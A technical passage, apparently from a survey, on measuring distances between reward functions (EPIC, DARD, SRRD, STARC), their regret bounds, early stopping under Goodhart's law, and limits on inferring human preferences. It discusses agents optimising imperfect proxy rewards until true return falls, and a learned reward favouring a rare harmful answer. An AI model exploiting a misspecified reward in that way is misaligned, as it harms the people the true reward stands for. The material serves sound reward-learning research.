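| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, those with a small EPIC distance from the true reward also produced good agents in both mazes, and the EPIC ranking was the same under all three coverage distributions. The other methods depended much more on coverage. Under NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from comparisons when coverage was random, but only twice as far when coverage came from the expert.

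The agents that AIRL trains alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so judging the rewards by those agents would have been misleading. New agents trained on the finished rewards failed, the pattern that McKinney and colleagues later studied. EPIC detected the problem without training a policy.

The comparison covers only four learned rewards, two good and two bad, so it shows that EPIC can tell the good pair from the bad pair but gives less evidence about finer differences. In the new maze, the reward learned from comparisons produced a better agent than the true reward did, so small differences in return may only reflect luck in training. Better evidence about finer differences comes from earlier versions of the same reward models, whose EPIC distances closely tracked the regret of agents trained on them. All the data came from the true reward,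 so the experiments do not show how well EPIC would work when the data contains the mistakes real people make.

### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward in the table, Mirage, to make these distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent trained on Mirage goes to that spot and does about as badly as the worst agent in the table.

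An expert never goes near the spot, so Mirage has a distance of only 0.00005 when measured on the expert's steps, far smaller than any learned reward's. A tester who chose the reward with the smallest distance would therefore choose Mirage, which was built to fail. Random movement rarely reaches the spot either, so the distance measured on random movement, 0.017, depends heavily on whether the sample includes the spot. Its confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.035.

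The regret bound still holds if the coverage distribution includes the spot, but it becomes useless. The best policy for Mirage stays near the spot, which makes up a tiny share of that distribution, so $K$ is enormous and a small distance allows a large regret. A test of average accuracy has the same problem with a rare harmful answer that a language model learns to give every time.

With the mixture of expert and random steps, the distance rises to 0.397, close to that of the state-only AIRL reward. The agent often gets around the wall by following the expert, then wanders away from the goal when it acts at random, so it reaches places that neither policy often visits alone. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the coverage distribution should include a broad range of plausible steps. But they trained their expert on the true reward, and a developer working on a new task may have no such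 expert. A mixture is also not guaranteed to reach the places where the reward is wrong.

More randomness does not solve the problem. When Gleave and colleagues sampled positions independently, so that the agent seemed to teleport, the distance for Mirage fell to 0.00006 because most samples were steps that could never happen. When they confined the agent to a small square that excluded the goal, Mirage again looked perfect, while the regression reward, which had produced an excellent agent, had a distance of 0.705.

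### Rewards for impossible steps

EPIC has another weakness that better coverage cannot fix. Its formula averages the reward over next states drawn independently of the current state and action, and many of the resulting steps are impossible. Suppose a robot in a corridor of 100 cells moves one cell left or right at each step. From a cell in the middle, it cannot reach 98 of the 100 cells that could be drawn as its next state.

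This does little harm when the reward is hand-written, because the program gives a sensible number for any step. But a neural network learns from steps that happened, so its output for a jump across the corridor could be anything, and EPIC includes that output in its averages. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this can make EPIC useless for judging learned rewards, which most need judging.

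Including impossible steps in the comparison is reasonable if the dynamics might change completely, because a step that cannot happen in training might be possible later, and two rewards that disagree about it could then lead to different behaviour. But a household robot will never be able to teleport, so a wrong reward for teleporting will not affect what it does.

### How DARD uses the dynamics

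Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), replaces the independent draws with states that the agent could reach. Let $S'$ be a state that a random action $A$ might lead to from $s$, and $S''$ a state that a random action might lead to from $s'$. The canonicalised reward is

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S'')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S',A,S'')].$$

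Shaping still cancels, because the potentials of $s$ and $s'$ disappear as they do in EPIC and the last term removes those of $S'$ and $S''$. DARD then applies the same correlation formula as EPIC. In the two-state example, where the agent can reach either state from anywhere, both methods give the same values.

The last term can still include impossible steps, because $S''$ is reachable from $s'$ but not necessarily from $S'$. If the corridor robot moves from cell 5 to cell 6, $S'$ is cell 4 or 6 and $S''$ is cell 5 or 7. Of the four combinations of $S'$ and $S''$, only the jump from 4 to 7 is impossible. A learned reward is more likely to be roughly right about this three-cell jump than about a jump of fifty cells.

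To use DARD, a tester needs a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can be a simulator or a neural network trained on recorded steps. It predicts only one step at a time, so its errors do not build up as they would over a long simulated episode. The tester must also expect the dynamics to stay much the same after deployment, which EPIC does not require.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a space while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. For each reward, the table gives its distances from the true reward, measured on steps from random actions, and the true return of an agent trained on it.

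| Reward | DARD, balls | EPIC, balls | Return, balls | DARD, arm | EPIC, arm | Return, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on impossible steps too | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
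| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Comparing the two regression rewards reveals the cause. Both produce good agents, but EPIC gives a small distance from the true reward only to the one whose training included impossible steps. For the robot arm, EPIC also places the reward learned from comparisons closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression reward, although the agent trained on the comparison reward earns less than half as much. DARD ranks these two rewards correctly.

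The Bouncing Balls result somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Wulfe and colleagues deliberately chose inputs for the reward models that would make impossible steps cause trouble. The robot arm is a fairer test because its reward models received the plain state and action, as in Gleave and colleagues' experiments.

DARD distances are also hard to interpret on their own. For the robot arm, a good reward and a bad one differ only slightly, at 0.050 and 0.064. In Bouncing Balls, an agent trained on a reward with a distance of 0.110 did better than one trained on the true reward. A tester could use DARD to rank reward models for one task, but could not choose a single cut-off that is safe for all tasks.

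Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the dynamics changed most distances very little. However, for the robot arm with coverage from an expert, the distance for the reward learned from comparisons fell from 0.251 to 0.210, because small errors in the predicted states changed the rewards noticeably. The ranking of the rewards stayed the same, but a poor model of the dynamics can make a bad reward look closer to the true reward than it is.

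### Where DARD works badly

DARD works less well when neighbouring steps have similar rewards, as they do in many robotics tasks with short time steps. For a reward that depends only on the current state, both methods' canonicalised rewards simplify to $\gamma$ times the difference between the reward at $s'$ and an average reward. EPIC takes this average over all states, while DARD takes it only over the states that can follow $s$.

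Suppose rewards vary by about 10 points across a room but by only about 0.1 within one step's reach, and the learned reward has independent errors of about 0.1 in each state. The errors are about 1% of the variation that EPIC uses, so the EPIC distance is about 0.005, but they are as large as the variation that DARD uses, so the DARD distance is about 0.38. Wulfe and colleagues found DARD's sensitivity to such errors in PointMaze, where EPIC had done well. They recommend DARD only for environments where at least some neighbouring steps have clearly different rewards.

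Wulfe and colleagues did not derive a regret bound for DARD, as *STARC* notes, so the case for it rests on results in a few simulations. EPIC's guarantee is usually too loose to certify a learned reward, but it does ensure that regret goes to zero as the distance does, provided coverage is adequate.

### When most steps are missing

A tester may have only a recorded set of steps and their rewards, and be unable to look up the reward for any other step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives an example of how small such a set can be. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 combinations of current and next cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

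EPIC doesn't fully cancel shaping when some rewards are missing. The usual implementation adds up the available rewards for leaving a state and divides by the number there would be if none were missing. If half are missing, the average removes only half of that state's potential. With a potential of 20, shaping still distorts the canonicalised reward by 10.

Nyanhongo and colleagues showed the effect in an example with eight states and potentials of up to 20. They shaped a reward in 1,000 random ways and canonicalised one step each time, which should always give the same result. The standard deviation of EPIC's results was 0 with all the data, 2.84 with a third of the steps missing, and 7.36 with about three quarters missing.

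Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses averages over steps that are likely to be in the data. Write $\bar R(X,Y)$ for the average reward of a random action that leads from $X$ to $Y$. The canonicalised reward is then

$$\begin{aligned} R(s,a,s') &- \bar R(s,S_2) + \gamma\,\bar R(s',S_1) - \gamma\,\bar R(S_3,S_4) \\ &- \gamma\,\bar R(S_2,S_6) + \gamma^2\,\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \gamma^2\,\bar R(S_4,S_5) + \gamma\,\bar R(S_3,S_6). \end{aligned}$$

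The states $S_1$ can follow $s'$, and the states $S_2$ can follow $s$. $S_3$ and $S_4$ are the starting states and next states of all the recorded steps. $S_5$ follows $S_1$, and $S_6$ follows $S_2$. The first line uses states near the step, like DARD, and an average over the whole dataset, like EPIC. It leaves the potentials of $S_1$, $S_2$, $S_3$ and $S_4$, which the four terms on the second line cancel. The potentials of $S_5$ and $S_6$ that these terms introduce also cancel.

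Only the last two terms pair states that don't necessarily follow one another. The data should still contain some of the steps these terms require, because $S_4$ contains every state in $S_1$, and $S_3$ contains every state in $S_2$.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also compared how much shaping each method could leave behind in the worst case. Let $M$ be the largest potential and $Z$ the largest reward. The limits are $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC, assuming the data include nearly all the steps that follow the dynamics. These limits overstate SRRD's advantage, because they express the leftover shaping relative to a maximum that grows with the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and the others have four, so SRRD gets a lower limit for the same amount of leftover shaping. SRRD does have a regret bound, though, which DARD lacks.

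The experiments are more persuasive. In grids of 20 by 20 cells, Nyanhongo and colleagues recorded steps from a reward and from its shaped version, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with less data than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data covered less than 10 percent of all combinations, however long the agent explored. In that case, EPIC did almost as badly as a correlation without canonicalisation.

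They then used the distances to identify which of several agents a reward function had come from, by looking for the most similar reward functions with known origins. They tried seven settings, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. On average over the 28 cases, the accuracies were:

| Distance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain correlation | 67.3% |
| EPIC | 69.9% |
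| DARD | 70.0% |
| SRRD | 73.6% |

SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 cases and better than DARD in 24. The average gain over each was a little under 4 percentage points, and the largest, in a simulated drone battle, was over 13. The experiment tested how well the methods recognise which agent a reward came from. It did not train agents to test whether the methods can also predict if a reward is safe to optimise, which is a different task.

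SRRD also requires a lot of computation. With 1,000 steps to canonicalise and 1,000 samples for the averages, EPIC takes on the order of a million operations, while SRRD and DARD take on the order of a billion.

### EPIC in recent work

Researchers still use EPIC to judge reward models when the true reward is available, which is when Yu and colleagues consider such distances particularly suitable. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to reward models that process images and text. Fine-tuning substantially reduced their EPIC distance from the true reward in every environment tested. The paper presents this as evidence that the rewards themselves had improved, and that the better policies were not just a side effect of useful shaping.

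EPIC can also measure how much a reward changes between versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents a benchmark for methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code, receives feedback on an agent trained with it, and revises the code. Repeated revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence.

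A reference reward may itself be wrong, which limits the usefulness of any distance measured from it. In the same benchmark, the reference rewards for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl give high scores to policies that do neither in a human way. Nine of 67 learned policies earned over 75 percent of the reference reward, and the two authors who rated them found all nine unnatural. Scripted policies scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A learned reward that matched one of these references perfectly would have an EPIC distance of zero, but it would also give high scores to unnatural movement.

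## STARC metrics and the regret they bound

EPIC ignores the environment when it compares rewards, so it counts disagreements that could never matter where the agent will work. *STARC* proposes a family of distances for testers who know that environment or can sample from it. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric gives two rewards a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies identically in that environment. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on regret, so a small distance rules out large losses, and a large one means that the learned reward badly misranks some pair of policies.

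### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

The tester first canonicalises each reward, replacing it with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The tester then divides the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters, and finally measures how far apart the two results are. Many formulas can fill each step. One that is practical in large environments is *value-adjusted levelling*:

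$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is any fixed policy, the same for both rewards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return under $R$ of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Averaging over the next state $S'$ removes $S'$-redistribution. The value terms cancel shaping, because shaping $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ lowers the value of each state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$.

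In the two-state example, let $\pi$ choose at random. Under the original reward, which gives 1 point for moving from x to y, the values are 0.75 at x and 0.25 at y. The reward for moving from x to y becomes 1 − 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The other rewards become −0.375 (x to x), 0.125 (y to x) and −0.125 (y to y).

EPIC gave the same four numbers, but only because the example is simple. An agent that moves at random is equally likely to go to x or y from either state, as EPIC's averages assume. Each state's value is then the average reward for leaving it plus a constant 0.25, so both formulas use the same potential. Each action also has only one possible result, so there is nothing to redistribute.

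The two methods give different results in the kitchen table example. The true reward gives 1 point for each step that ends with a clean table. The altered version instead gives 4 points for wiping a dirty table if the wipe fails and none if it works. With a cloth that works 80 percent of the time, both average 0.8 points per wipe. Value-adjusted levelling turns them into the same reward, but the EPIC distance between them, computed with all steps equally likely, is larger than the distance between two uncorrelated rewards.

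| Cloth | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Works 80 percent of the time | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always works | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The second row shows a drawback of using the dynamics. With the better cloth, the two rewards no longer rank policies the same way, and the tester has to recalculate the distance to find that out.

The STARC distances in this table use the $L_2$ norm both to normalize the rewards and to measure the distance between them, then halve the result so that it runs from 0 to 1, as in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Almost all pairs of rewards should be about 0.71 apart on this scale, not near 0.5 as that paper states. This is because two random rewards in a large environment are nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart before halving.

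### Soundness and completeness

Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under the true and the learned reward. Suppose someone replaces policy $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ because the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. The worst-case regret is the most true reward they could lose this way, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies:

$$W(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{\Delta_1}\,\max\big\{J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\text{ such that }\; J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)\big\}.$$

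Here $\Delta_1$ is that gap, measured in true return.

A pseudometric $d$ is *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that $W \le U d$ for every pair of rewards, so a small distance guarantees low regret. It is *complete* if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that $W \ge L d$ for every pair, soregret can be low only if the distance is small. When all policies earn the same under the true reward, no policy has any regret, and completeness requires only that $d$ be zero if all policies also earn the same under the learned reward. *STARC* proves that every STARC metric is both sound and complete.

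Any two metrics that are both sound and complete therefore differ by at most constant factors. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two such metrics, then $L_1 d_1 \le W \le U_2 d_2$, so $d_1$ is at most $U_2/L_1$ times $d_2$, and the same argument works in reverse. The paper concludes that it gives "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards, though this holds only up to constant factors and only if one accepts $W$ as the right kind of regret.

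### Two rewards with the same best policy

$W$ covers every pair of policies, so it can be large even when an agent that finds the best policy loses nothing. Compare the original two-state reward with the one that gives a point for moving from y to x instead. If the agent starts equally often in each state, the returns are:

| Policy | Original reward | Reward for y to x |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | 1 |
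| Go to y and stay there | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go to x and stay there | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never move | 0 | 0 |

Moving at every step is best under both rewards. But someone who judges by the second reward would switch from going to y and staying there to going to x and staying there, and lose 0.5 points under the original reward, half of its range.

The regret can be even larger with policies that mix actions. An agent that always leaves x, and leaves y 40 percent of the time, gets 0.75 under the original reward and 0.5 under the second. Going to x and staying there gets at least 0.5 under the second reward but 0 under the original, so the worst-case regret is 0.75.

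The next table compares distance and worst-case regret for several learned rewards when the original is the true one.

| Learned reward | STARC distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original, shaped or doubled | 0 | 0 |
| Original, plus 0.01 for y to x | 0.004 | 0.0075 |
| Reward for y to x only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Original, minus 3 for staying at y | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Negative of the original | 1 | 1 |

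In every row, the regret is between one and two times the distance. The first four learned rewards have the same best policy as the original.

### The geometry behind the theorem

A plot of the two-state example shows each policy as a point, with its return under the original reward on the horizontal axis and its return under the y-to-x reward on the vertical axis. The four policies in the table of returns are the corners of a kite, and every other policy lies on or inside it. Someone who judges by the y-to-x reward is indifferent between all the points on a horizontal line. The worst-case regret comes from the longest such line inside the kite, which is at height 0.5 and runs from 0 to 0.75.

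The general proof works with the discounted number of times a policy makes each transition. These counts make each policy a point in a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a direction in which return increases. Canonicalisation removes the parts of a reward that don't affect comparisons between points of the solid, and normalisation removes differences in length between rewards. The distance between two rewards is then, in effect, the angle between their directions.

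If the angle is small, the surfaces of equal learned return are almost parallel to those of equal true return. Moving along a surface of equal learned return then changes the true return only slightly, because the solid has bounded width. This gives soundness. For completeness, the solid has some thickness in each of its dimensions, so a ball fits inside it. Crossing the ball along a surface of equal learned return changes the true return by an amount that grows with the angle, so there is always a pair of policies with a loss of that size.

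The proofs show that $U$ and $L$ exist but do not give their values. Working through the soundness proof for the original two-state reward gives a factor of about 4.5. EPIC's bound had a factor of 64 for the same reward, though that bound must also hold for other dynamics.

### Why EPIC is not sound in this sense

EPIC's regret bound multiplies the distance by the typical size of the true reward, $\lVert R_1 \rVert_2$, but soundness requires a bound proportional to the range of returns. A reward can be very large on individual steps even though policies differ very little in return, if most of the reward cancels on average.

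With the original cloth, suppose two rewards both add 80 points when wiping a dirty table fails and subtract 20 when it works. These amounts don't affect any policy's expected return, since 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 20 = 0. The first reward also adds a point for every step that ends with a clean table, and the second subtracts a point. The two rank all policies in opposite orders, so both their STARC distance and their worst-case regret are 1. But their EPIC distance is only 0.017, because the amounts they share are much larger than the one point that each adds or subtracts for a clean table.

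EPIC's bound still holds here, but it allows a loss of about 790 points when the best policy is worth only 9.76. Raising the 80 and the 20 in proportion brings the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero, but the size of the reward grows as fast as the distance shrinks, so the bound never becomes informative.

This counts against EPIC only if the cloth is sure to stay the same. With a cloth that fails half the time, both rewards would give about 30 points per wipe. A robot trained on either would keep spilling and wiping, so a small distance between them would be appropriate.

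EPIC is not complete either, even when every environment matters. In an earlier counterexample, two rewards swap 1 and 0.5 points between the two results of a single action, yet rank policies identically under all dynamics. With two states, two actions and a discount of 0.9, the EPIC distance between them is 0.36.

*STARC* criticises DARD on different grounds. DARD's canonicalised reward includes a term that depends jointly on the current and next states, whereas a potential depends on only one state. It is therefore unclear whether the canonicalised reward ranks policies as the original did. Canonicalising twice can also give a different result from canonicalising once.

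The paper also constructs a case in which DARD overstates a difference. Three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, every possible step earns zero, and two rewards differ only on impossible steps. DARD gives them a positive distance although no policy is better than any other. This happens only if the comparison includes impossible steps, because both canonicalised rewards are zero on the possible ones. But impossible steps can also affect a comparison restricted to possible ones, as in the corridor robot example, where DARD's formula includes a three-cell jump.

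### Can any distance bound regret from below?

Gleave and colleagues wrote that no distance between rewards can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. In their example, the next state is random, so a reward that doesn't depend on the action causes no regret.

This is compatible with completeness, because a STARC metric is calculated from the dynamics of one environment. In the random environment, value-adjusted levelling turns every reward of this kind into zero, because the average reward for the step plus the discounted value of the next state equals the value of the current state, which the formula subtracts. All such rewards are therefore at distance zero from one another, as they should be. Gleave and colleagues' remark applies to a distance fixed before the agent's environment is known.

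### How well the distances predict regret

*STARC* tests 223 ways of measuring the distance between rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Most combine one of six canonicalisation options (including none) with norms for the second and third steps. The researchers drew pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps to get both similar and dissimilar pairs, comparing 49,152 pairs in total. They calculated how closely each distance correlated with regret.

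| Canonicalisation | Correlation with regret, $L_2$ norms | Best correlation with any norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| Value-adjusted, without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 | 0.873 |

Value-adjusted levelling did better than EPIC's canonicalisation with 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. It was also less sensitive to the choice of norms. With normalisation, its correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, whereas one combination reduced EPIC's to 0.052. Still, the metrics with correlations of 0.707 and 0.873 are both STARC metrics, which the theory treats as equivalent up to constants, so those constants matter in practice.

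The distance with the highest score is not a STARC metric, because it doesn't remove S'-redistribution. It weights each step by its probability, which the paper suggests may have a similar effect. Better norms remove much of EPIC's and DARD's disadvantage.

The experiment doesn't test the worst case that the theorems concern, because it measures regret as the loss under one reward from using the other's best policy, averaged over both directions. Its random rewards were also less regular than hand-written ones usually are. They gave independent values to every combination of state, action and next state, although only about 5 of the 32 states could realistically follow any given action. Most of these values therefore described practically impossible steps, which EPIC counts and value-adjusted levelling ignores.

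The other test used Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where states are continuous and the tester has to estimate everything from samples. Without the halving, the scale runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated STARC distance |
|---|---|
| True reward, shaped | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

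The order is right, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. An estimate of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 between two canonicalised rewards that should be identical. According to the paper, the likely cause is that the calculation adds up absolute differences, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. One source of error is the value function, which a neural network had to learn first. A tester could use these estimates to rank candidate rewards, but not to derive a regret guarantee, because even a perfect reward would appear far from the true reward.

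### What the guarantee requires

The most important restriction on STARC metrics is that they depend on one environment. *STARC* argues that this is not serious, since the tester only has to sample from the dynamics and can use those of the deployment environment. That works if that environment is available for testing, but otherwise a distance of zero in the simulator does not limit regret in deployment, because S'-redistribution can give an action any average reward once the action's dynamics change.

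The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions. The Reacher test calculated a STARC metric in a continuous environment, but the proofs don't cover that case because they rely on all norms being equivalent up to constants, which is true only in finitely many dimensions.

Even in finite environments, the constant can become too large to be useful. In the earlier example with a clear, a vague and a harmful answer, the learned reward overrated the harmful one. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true rewards on the developer's data, because harmful answers were rare. A STARC metric that weights the three answers equally gives a distance of 0.91, which reveals this error.

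Suppose there are a million possible answers, half worth 1 point and half worth 0, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives 2 points to one of the answers worth 0. The distance is only 0.002, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives that answer and has the largest possible regret. $U$ must therefore be at least 500, and it grows with the square root of the number of answers. Soundness ensures that regret vanishes with the distance in any fixed environment, but in an environment as large as a language model's, the distance may have to be tiny before the bound guarantees low regret.

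Worst-case regret can also be too strict. The two-state reward with a penalty for staying at y is at distance 0.58 from the original, yet a competent optimiser would lose nothing by using it. The strict standard makes sense if training may stop at an imperfect policy or if nobody knows which policies the optimiser will compare. *STARC* suggests looking for weaker criteria that would accept more rewards.

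### How far to optimise an imperfect reward

A developer can also use a bound on the distance to decide when to stop training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when an agent optimises a *proxy*, a reward that is only similar to the true one. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this setting, the law predicts that optimising the proxy will first increase the true return and then reduce it.

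The distance between the proxy reward and the true reward is the angle between them after projection onto the space of policies. This angle is a STARC metric. When training starts inside the solid of possible policies, it can move straight in the proxy's direction, and the true return also rises if the angle is below 90 degrees. Eventually training reaches a face of the solid and has to turn along it, and moving in the new direction may lower the true return.

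Suppose the developer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$. Let $\eta^{\pi}$ be the vector of discounted counts of a policy's actions in each state, and $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ the length of the projected proxy. The rule is to stop at policy $\pi_i$ as soon as

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert,$$

where $J_1$ is now the return under the proxy. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour. With an angle of 30 degrees, training stops when this rate falls below half of its maximum. While the rate stays above the threshold, every reward within the angle must be increasing, including the true one. Once it falls below, at least one of them would decrease.

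The two-state example shows both the protection and its drawback. Suppose the y-to-x reward is the proxy and the original is the true reward, which gives an angle of 48 degrees. Training starts from random behaviour, with a true return of 0.5, and moves in a straight line until it reaches the edge of the kite, where the true return is 0.75. The rate then drops from 0.55 to 0.27, below the threshold of 0.41, so training stops. If it had continued along the edge, it would have reached the best policy, with a true return of 1.

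But the developer doesn't know that. Another reward, also 48 degrees from the proxy, gives 1.33 points for moving from y to x and takes away 1 point for moving from x to y. If that were the true reward, continuing would have reduced the return from 0.42 to 0.33.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of environment, true reward and proxy. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases without the rule and in none with it. The table shows how much true reward was lost through early stopping when they used Boltzmann-rational policies to represent increasing optimisation.

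| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 37% |
| Grid with rewards at the end | 31% | 22% |
| Tree of choices | 21% | 9% |
| Random dynamics | 10% | 0.1% |

In four out of five cases there was no decline to prevent, so the rule could only reduce the reward. It therefore suits tasks where a decline would be much worse than mediocre performance. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

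The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as unrestricted optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this limit from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

A commenter on a blog post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this assumes away the main difficulty. When British authorities paid for dead snakes, people began to farm them, and the count of dead snakes stopped being even a roughly accurate proxy. Knowing in advance that a proxy is approximately right everywhere would rule out such cases.

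One of the paper's authors largely agreed. The angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, while people usually judge two rewards similar because the rewards agree on the behaviour seen so far. Many familiar failures involve rewards that seem close in that sense but have a large angle between them. The author also conceded that many of the quantities in the rule are hard to estimate, and thought the rule would be most useful in training that keeps updating the reward, where developers could use the threshold to decide when to collect more information about the true reward before optimising further.

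## Errors in the assumed model of human behaviour

Reward learning needs a model of human behaviour, and nobody follows the standard models exactly. Developers need further assumptions about people, whether they try to learn the model from the same data as the reward or rely on a slightly wrong model leading to only a slightly wrong reward.

### Learning the human model and the reward together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that is given the environment and a person's policy $\pi$, which specifies exactly what the person would do in every state, but no information about how rational the person is. The learner tries to split $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns reward functions into policies. A pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R) = \pi$.

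Every reward function fits with some planner. Suppose the owner of the kitchen table always wipes it when it is dirty. All of these pairs explain that:

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| A clean table | Takes the best action |
| A dirty table | Takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Wipes dirty tables whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what they do, at 1 point per action | Takes whatever earns most immediately |

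Different pairs of a reward function and a model of how a person chooses actions can predict the same behaviour, so watching the person for longer can't separate them. Watching in other environments doesn't help either, because each pair has a version that fits the behaviour there too. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible. The data can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable model of the person.

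When several explanations fit equally well, the usual approach is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

1. A program that contains a planner and a reward needs only a few more lines to compute the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce either of the last two pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
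3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its input also takes only a few lines. "Wants a clean table and chooses well" is therefore about as simple as "wants a dirty table and chooses badly".
4. A pair that people would find reasonable has to describe how strongly each bias affects each decision. It is therefore more complex than the pairs in step 2.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay, an effect that is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person. But the third step is a serious problem even without the fourth. A few lines of code can matter because each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so a ten-bit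 difference favours the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. Yet the shorter program may not be the right one, because "take the best action" and "take the worst action" are equally easy to write. One could design a programming language in which the right pair is very short, but that would require already knowing which pair is right.

### Assumptions from outside the data

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which do not come from observation alone, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough for a machine to infer what people want. For example, assuming that people usually choose what is better for them rules out the possibility that a table's owner wants a dirty table and always fails to get one. The Boltzmann model makes a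 much stronger normative assumption because it also fixes how often people make mistakes of each size.

How a person reaches a decision can also provide information about what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in either case, but someone who could inspect her reasoning would know what she wants, provided they knew what each part of it represented. Working out what the parts represent in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

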